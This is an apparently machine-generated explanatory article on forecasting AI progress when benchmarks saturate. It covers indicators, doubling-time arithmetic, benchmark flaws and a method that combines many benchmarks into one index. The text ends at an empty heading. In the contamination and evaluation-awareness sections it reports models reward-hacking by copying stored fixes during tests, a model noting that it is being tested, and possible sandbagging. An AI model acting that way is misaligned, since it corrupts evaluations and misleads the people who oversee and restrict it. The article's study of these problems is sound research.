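# Forecasting AI progress when benchmarks no longer track capability

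## What forecasters need from an indicator

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how fast AI systems are improving and when they will reach a given level of ability. These estimates matter for safety because the risks grow with the systems' abilities, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that most of the research happens inside the leading AI companies, so outsiders and policymakers have trouble judging the pace.

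Forecasters have mostly relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The simplest forecast fits a line to past scores and extends it. This method works for fewer and fewer benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. To judge how fast AI is improving, forecasters have turned to other evidence, such as the length of the tasks that models complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and what customers pay for it.

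Forecasters want to know about capability, meaning what an AI system can do across a range of tasks rather than how it scores on any one test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics. People who want an AI system to file taxes or price insurance care whether it can do mathematics, and a score on one mathematics test matters to them only as evidence of that. Since nobody can observe capability directly, forecasters choose an indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for it.

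### Milestones

A forecast also needs a target, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a poor one because its predicted date depends heavily on the definition. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 if AGI means that unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 if it means that every occupation becomes fully automatable. The group, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely dropped the term and uses narrower milestones, each of which one could in principle test. Three of these milestones recur throughout the forecasting literature.

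| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. | With no human coders, and 5% of the company's computing power, the AI gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. | With 1% of the computing power, the AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers at the level of the company's best. It must also qualify as an AC. |
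| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time. |

AC and SAR concern only AI research and development (AI R&D). They matter to forecasters because an AI that does this work could speed up the arrival of all later capabilities. TED-AI is far broader, and AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

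### Three links between a number and a date

A forecast based on an indicator requires three things to be true. The indicator must be measured correctly, a rise in it must reflect a rise in what AI can do, and some known value of it must correspond to the milestone being forecast. An assumption about which value corresponds to the milestone is called an anchor. An example is "an AI that makes programmers 20 times faster is an Automated Coder." All three requirements apply to every kind of evidence about AI progress, from pooled test scores to revenue, and few kinds are strong on more than one or two.

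Correct measurement is the most ordinary of the three requirements, but it still often fails. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reported these figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's Joel Becker told him that one more or one fewer task in the test suite might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20.

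Whether a number moves with capability is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check this. For instance, results should predict later performance, and they should correlate with results on tests of similar abilities and only with those. AI benchmarks do badly on this last check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 of them and found that model rankings on tests with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", agreed about as closely as rankings on tests with the same label. In some cases, a shared answer format or task structure predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. This makes it harder to forecast reasoning in particular. It is less of a problem for forecasting general capability, since a common factor behind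 all the tests would produce the same pattern, although so would a general skill at handling test formats.

An indicator can also rise along with capability but at the wrong rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. He draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and holds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If he is right, METR's chart correctly shows capability rising but shows it rising too steeply, so a forecaster who extends the trend will predict dates that are too early.

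Anchors have the least evidence behind them, because no one has yet measured an AI that has reached the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, writing about his own group's model, asks whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough for an Automated Coder (AC), or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. In a later update, AI Futures Project doubts that any finite value corresponds to AC. Revenue has a similar weakness, because accountants can measure it well but nobody knows how much annual revenue would correspond to AGI. One suggestion, in the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), is to watch for the point at which AI coding revenue looks set to pass the combined income of all software engineers, which at least ties the number to the work in question.

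Kokotajlo's group prefers to anchor on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work, where 1x means no effect. In the group's update, Kokotajlo's median guess for AC is 20x. A commenter objected that speeding up engineers is different in kind from replacing them, since any factor multiplied by zero engineers gives zero work. A formula from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, illustrates the objection. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). A 20x speed-up means that AI does 95% of the tasks, and a company without engineers would have nobody to do the other 5%. AI Futures Project's full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and in the median case it puts uplift at 32x when AC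 arrives. The group expects the true figure to be a little lower, because the model does not account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Uplift is therefore a defensible anchor, but it depends on the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task, as well as on the uplift figure itself.

### From a trend to a date

With an indicator and an anchor in hand, the basic calculation is short. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If that rate holds, then

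time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the growth still needed. If an indicator has to grow eightfold and doubles every four months, it needs three more doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), which take 12 months.

Lee makes the same calculation for time horizons. Assuming a doubling time of six or seven months, he expects models to complete week-long tasks (40 working hours) in 2027 and month-long tasks (160 hours) in 2028. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is about 3.7 doublings short of the month-long target, or 22 to 26 months at that rate. With a doubling time of four months, which Kokotajlo thinks fits the more recent data, those doublings would take about 15 months.

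An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. An error in the target or the current value only adds or removes doublings, so it affects the forecast less than one might expect. One month and 100 years differ by a factor of 1,200, but that is only about ten doublings, or roughly three and a half years if each takes four months. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans almost four doublings.

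The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling, so it doesn't suit percentage scores, which cannot pass 100 even if capability keeps growing. Uplift starts at 1x rather than zero, so AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one, which makes a rise from 1.5x to 2x a doubling of the effect. Some indices already use a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth adds a fixed number of points per year. For these, the forecaster divides the remaining points by the yearly gain.

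Growth at a constant doubling time is exponential, and it makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. In faster-than-exponential (or superexponential) growth, each doubling takes less time than the last and the line bends upward. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, an eightfold rise takes just under 11 months, compared with 12 at a constant doubling time. That difference would be too small to detect in most AI measurements. A rise of about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, takes 26 months instead of 40. Because the doubling times add up to a finite total of 40 months, the curve goes to infinity at month 40.

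AI Futures Project argues that a time horizon can be infinite. If AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of every length, then no finite horizon describes that AI, and the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Automated research could also accelerate the trend, as better AI speeds up the development of its successors. But growth in computing power, investment and energy supply may slow, which would hold the trend back. Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but leans against reading the faster progress since 2024 as its beginning. Other benchmarks sped up as well, including ones for which theory gives no reason to expect such a curve. Companies had also just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and they cannot keep expanding it at the same rate.

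The choice between the curves can matter more than everything else in a forecast. Kwa found that one parameter in the AI Futures model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter. The arithmetic above supports this, since the two curves nearly coincide over the few doublings for which good data exist.

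### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event a forecaster cares about, and a lagging one changes afterwards. The public often gets benchmark scores late, which makes them less useful as leading indicators, even though a model can pass a test long before it alters anyone's work. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out that companies choose when to announce scores and usually do so when they release a product. A company could have a much stronger model in private, so Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal score on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

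During METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic in 2026, the company had three recent unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Cotra prefers evidence from observed productivity, especially inside AI companies. She would ask what share of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, and how much decision-making authority the company gives AI. These figures reflect capability more directly than any test score does, but they come later, because staff have to adopt a model and reorganise their work around it before the effect shows. A jump in programmers' output comes after the training of the model that caused it, but can still come years before a later milestone such as the Automated Coder.

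### Three uses of an indicator

Predicting when AI will reach a milestone is the most demanding use of an indicator because it requires all three links, plus a judgment about the shape of the curve over a stretch with no data.

Detecting an acceleration requires less. Forecasters don't need an anchor to see whether the slope has changed, and even a biased measurement will do if the bias stays constant. AI Futures Project relies on this when it uses surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a coding uplift of 1.25x in one survey and 4x about seven months later. The group concedes that the staff probably overestimate, but argues that the growth is real unless the overestimation has also grown. That reasoning is sound, but the lower figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the higher one is a geometric mean from the later survey, so part of the rise could come from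 the change in method.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest sign of an acceleration, but whether the curve appears can depend on whose benchmarks are combined. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, AI Futures Project places the same model above the long-term trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted by The Indian Express, found that AECI scores had risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The central estimate was 1.9x, and the 95% confidence interval ran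 from 1.5x to 2.8x. That interval excludes a constant rate, at least on this index, but it leaves the size of the acceleration uncertain and doesn't show when any milestone will be reached.

Ruling out a dangerous ability requires an upper bound on that ability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's interval, 66 hours, is therefore much more relevant than the best estimate of 12 hours. Setting an upper bound also requires tasks that the model fails. If it passes nearly every task in a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability.

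Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and judged the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests and the lack of any public report since the model's release that it had automated a key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had addressed full automation of research, when AI could contribute to the same danger well before that point by substantially speeding up AI R&D.

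## How benchmarks stop tracking capability

Some benchmark flaws make scores too low, so forecasters expect progress too late, and others make scores too high, so they expect it too early. Saturation is different because it hides how good the best models are.

### Saturation

Even a flawless test saturates once models become good enough. Test designers often describe the relation between ability and score with the logistic curve:

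score = σ(capability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose two models are 2 units apart. On a test whose difficulty is halfway between them, they score 27% and 73%, a gap of 46 points. On a test that is 6 units easier, they score 99.3% and 99.9%, a gap of less than 1 point. By the usual formula for sampling error, an evaluator could tell them apart with fewer than ten questions on the first test but would need about 870 on the easier one.

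The curve is also a reason not to extrapolate percentage scores in a straight line. When capability grows at a steady rate, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the last phase looks like a slowdown in AI progress. A forecaster can undo the curve by converting each score back into units of capability, using ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), but this works badly for scores near 100%. On a 100-question test, 98% converts to 3.9 units, 99% to 4.6, and 100% to infinity.

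More elaborate estimates have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of the longest tasks that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, can do without writing out its reasoning. The estimate was 150 minutes, but Astra had saturated ten of the benchmarks behind it. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, roughly an eighth of the original.

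Akhtar and colleagues of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added others, mainly widely cited ones. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, then computed a saturation index, exp(−*R*²). They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold.

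The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on one setting. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root, which inflates the standard error. On a 500-question test with scores around 80%, a gap of seven points then counts as high saturation, whereas the ordinary formula would set the limit at about 1.5 points. When they varied this setting, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but fewer than a quarter stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The index also measures only how close the top scores are, so a test on which every leading model does equally badly can count as saturated. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

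Larger tests were less saturated, as the sampling formula predicts. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but the sample had only eight private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit.

### How long recent tests lasted

On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, gives GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, as an example of a durable test. It came out at the end of 2023 and, in his view, saturated only in the winter of 2025.

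FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was nearly saturated about 14 months after the original 50 problems were completed on 30 June 2025, a date given by systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13%, by GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and considered 60–70% the most likely range. Their forecast may have been too low partly because scores rise fastest in the middle of a logistic curve, and partly because Epoch AI repaired the test in June 2026, which raised the score that a model could reach.

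The ARC-AGI tests, abstract puzzles meant to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, have been similarly short-lived. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Within six months of ARC-AGI-3's release, Astra had scored 99.9% on it under one set of test conditions but 62.7% under another.

### Faulty questions

A test with errors has a ceiling below 100%. Lee gives the example of MMLU, an older general-knowledge test with errors in about 6.5% of its questions. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024 and can hardly score higher without cheating.

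SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, has a lower ceiling. Each problem asks a model to fix a real bug in open-source software. The model sees the bug report and the code, but not the tests that grade its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the tests rejected correct fixes. In one problem, the tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails.

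The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems OpenAI chose to audit. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If none of those can be solved fairly, a perfect model that doesn't cheat would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so this ceiling could account for the whole apparent slowdown.

FrontierMath had far more errors than Epoch AI assumed. When Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 repaired and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

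These errors undermine one of the group's earlier conclusions. In 2025 the group pooled results from many models over many attempts and guessed that the models would never solve about 30% of the problems in the three easier tiers, even with unlimited retries. It attributed 10 percentage points of that to errors in the problems and concluded that the other 20 were likely beyond the models of the time. With errors in 42% of problems, faulty problems alone could explain the full 30%, although some of the errors may not have prevented a correct answer.

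Errors of this kind make progress appear to level off, so forecasts put future advances too late. Correcting the errors produces a sudden jump in scores that looks like an acceleration. Tier 4 scores from before and after June 2026 therefore don't belong on the same trend line.

### The harness

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A poor harness can hide much of what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

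| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost | Score with reasoning effort set to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 | 35.2% |
| Provider Adapter | Its private reasoning, with summaries of long histories | 99.9% | $19,000 | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest setting with the Standard harness.

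OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, attributes Sol's poor results to the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this explanation.

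The choice of harness depends on the question. OpenAI recommends the settings its products use, which suits someone who wants to know what deployed systems can do. ARC Prize wants a minimal, common harness so that it can compare companies fairly, and a forecaster measuring a trend needs that consistency too. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

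Improvements to a harness can also look like improvements to the model. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main development of the 2025 competition was the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly revises a candidate solution to each task using feedback. Some loops were added to commercial models. The gains are real for anyone who uses the whole system, but they don't show how fast the underlying models improve.

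### Contamination, reward hacking and training for the test

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers put the share at 27.4% and human engineers put it at 34.1%.

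Some of these flaws raise scores. The engineers judged that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. That leaves roughly a quarter of the tasks with tests that were too strict or instructions that were vague or misleading. If those tasks were unsolvable as written, a model could not legitimately score much above 75%. The top score was higher, so models either could reasonably guess some of the unstated requirements or had got the answers some other way.

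Models may score well on a benchmark because its problems or answers were in their training data, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because it uses bugs from open-source software, whose fixes are public. In its audit of the benchmark, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem test. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of certain fixes. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact text pattern that the original programmer had used. The audit shows contamination in models from all three companies, but not how much it raised each model's score.

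A more direct measurement compares a model's scores on problems it could have seen with its scores on similar problems it could not have seen. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-back ones in the three easier tiers. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this comparison gives no good evidence of contamination.

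Astra's results on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, are more suspicious. Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze. Contamination could explain much of that gap, although the rebuilt test may be harder.

Models can also look up answers during the test. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying fixes from the software's stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted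 internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model lost only 14 points, even though retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87, or 63%. It could apparently have passed most of those tasks without copying the answer, either by solving the problem or by recalling the fix from training. How often a model cheats is therefore a poor guide to how much cheating inflates its score, which also matters for METR's time horizons.

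A company can raise its models' benchmark scores without cheating, by training them on tasks that resemble the test. The models gain a real skill, but a narrower one than the scores imply. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results when they released models, so each had a reason to do well on it. Keeping the questions private offers limited protection. Burnham points out that someone at an AI company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble a hidden benchmark, and outsiders would struggle to tell the higher score from general progress.

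This inflation tends to grow over time because newer models have trained on more recent data and are better at finding shortcuts, and developers have had longer to prepare for popular tests. Scores then rise faster than capability, so a forecaster who extrapolates from them will expect milestones too early.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 showed a sign of this when it wrote, in its reasoning about a SWE-bench problem, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This one remark doesn't show that the model worked differently as a result, or how often models notice they are being tested. But a bug report with no user attached is easy to identify as a test, and a model that remembers the problem from training has an even better clue.

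A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias its score in either direction. The model might take more care in a test than in ordinary work, so its score would overstate what users get. It might also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, for example if it had reason to expect that a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. Occasional sandbagging adds noise and some delay to a forecaster's trend. It is more serious for anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because a low score then no longer sets an upper bound on what the model can do. Evaluators can remove some cues. In OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 runs, the models did not know how they would be scored and could not see their scores.

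### Tasks that are easy to check

Even accurate scores cover only the kinds of work someone could turn into a test. Lee points out that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear goals and answers that are easy to verify. In a workplace, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Much of this bias arises because human graders are slow and expensive, while a program can check thousands of numerical answers or run software tests in seconds. Developers can also use automatic checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. Benchmarks thus tend to sample the areas where AI improves fastest. This matters more for forecasts of TED-AI, which covers nearly all cognitive tasks, than for forecasts of an Automated Coder, because software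 tests can check much of a programmer's work.

Human graders don't fully solve the problem. They score both GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. At the time of the podcast, Burnham described GDPval as close to saturated, while AI systems were far from completing most Remote Labor Index jobs. GDPval supplies the documents each task needs and usually asks for a written document. A high score suggests that AI can take over such assignments but doesn't show that AI can do the job they came from.

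Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work may be hard to close. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than he saw when models scored around 50%. He suspects that long, messy tasks are hard to capture in any benchmark. Burnham replies that people expected more of these tests than they were built to show, and that the surge in AI investment and revenue suggests the scores did signal something important. Their disagreement is partly about timing. Economic effects can lag years behind a capability, so a forecaster who dates them from a benchmark score could be years too early.

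### Building harder tests

Burnham argues that benchmarks aren't finished, because someone can build one from any task that people want done and that AI still fails at after half a day of serious attempts to make it work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Astra solved two of them (3%).

It is hard to set a new test at the right difficulty. Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate a program from its documentation and observed behavior, without seeing the source code. The designers can make the test harder by choosing bigger programs. Adamczewski, its main engineer, intended it to be very difficult, but AI systems had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. They had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses, with little confidence,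 would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They had not yet finished the hardest tasks, which involve programs of around 100,000 lines.

Suppose a test takes six months to build and should stay useful for another year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold over those 18 months, so the designers need tasks that much longer than the ones AI can complete when they start. They also have trouble checking their own work on tasks this difficult. OpenAI notes that better models make it easier to find faults in a benchmark, so designers may discover many of the errors only when models are already close to solving it.

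Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $800,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to participate.

Some of these costs will fall. Adamczewski guesses, without much confidence, that AI already makes him twice as fast at building benchmarks, and a larger team could write many tasks in parallel. Burnham suggests publishing a few hard examples first and dropping the project if models solve them quickly. He also thinks it reasonable to compare benchmarking budgets with AI companies' revenue, which would make even a test costing millions of dollars affordable. He thinks a test that models saturate on release day is still worth having because it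 shows what they can do.

But a new test is also harder to forecast from, because its first scores can't show a trend. Forecasters can connect those scores to older results only through models tested on both benchmarks.

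## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Overlapping benchmarks can cover a longer period than any single benchmark. If some models took both an old benchmark and its harder successor, a forecaster can use their scores to measure how much harder the successor is, and then compare models that took only one of the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but on a different numerical scale.

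### From scores to capability

The method gives each model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Together they predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve from the previous section. The only addition is the slope, which sets how quickly scores climb as capability increases. If all tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models soon go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower slope and stays informative for longer.

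The estimation has four steps:

1. Collect the scores. After dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 cells, so about four in five were empty.
2. Start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predict the scores that exist.
3. Adjust all the numbers together to make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.
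4. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The calculation uses no release dates or training costs, so it doesn't assume that capability rises over time.

To see how the overlap works, suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and a middle model took both. Set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and assume for now that both slopes are 1.

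| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 73% | 5 |

With a slope of 1, the gap between capability and difficulty is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The easy test therefore puts the old model at 0 and the middle model at about 2. The middle model's 12% on the hard test puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. The new model's 73% puts it 1 unit above that, at 5. The old and new models never took the same test, yet the method places them 5 units apart. It also predicts the missing scores, about 2% for the old model on the hard test and about 99% for the new one on the easy test.

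This result depends on the assumed slope. If the hard test's slope were 2, its difficulty would be 3 and the new model's capability 3.5, so the gap between the middle model and the new one would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. One shared model is enough to find a test's difficulty if the slope is known, but finding both the difficulty and the slope takes at least two shared models. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for a model before it publishes an ECI score.

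### Testing the method

Ho and colleagues first compared the method's predictions with the actual scores. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Because the researchers used these same scores for the estimates, the comparison shows that one number per model summarises the data fairly well, but not that it predicts new results.

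Another analysis compared capability with METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models to fit the relation and the rest to test it. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

#### Forecasts

The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extrapolating this linear trend gives about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

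The researchers also found that the same method, if used in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as a hard case because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Newer data allow a rough check of the forecast. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit corresponds to about 24 points. At that rate, the forecast line implies an ECI of about 161 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5.

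The paper's conversion of capability into task length is less reliable. It forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But its formula, exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58) minutes, gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4. That is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks, neither of which matches the forecast. Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores.

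#### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. To measure this, Ho and colleagues related capability to *F*, the amount of computation used in training:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The factor *k* is how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models in each family differ in computation but share a training recipe. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

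That estimate rests on only 12 LLaMA models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of four and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The confidence intervals together run from 1 (no improvement) to 50, which is too wide to help a forecaster much. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training. The central figure is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

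#### Detecting an acceleration

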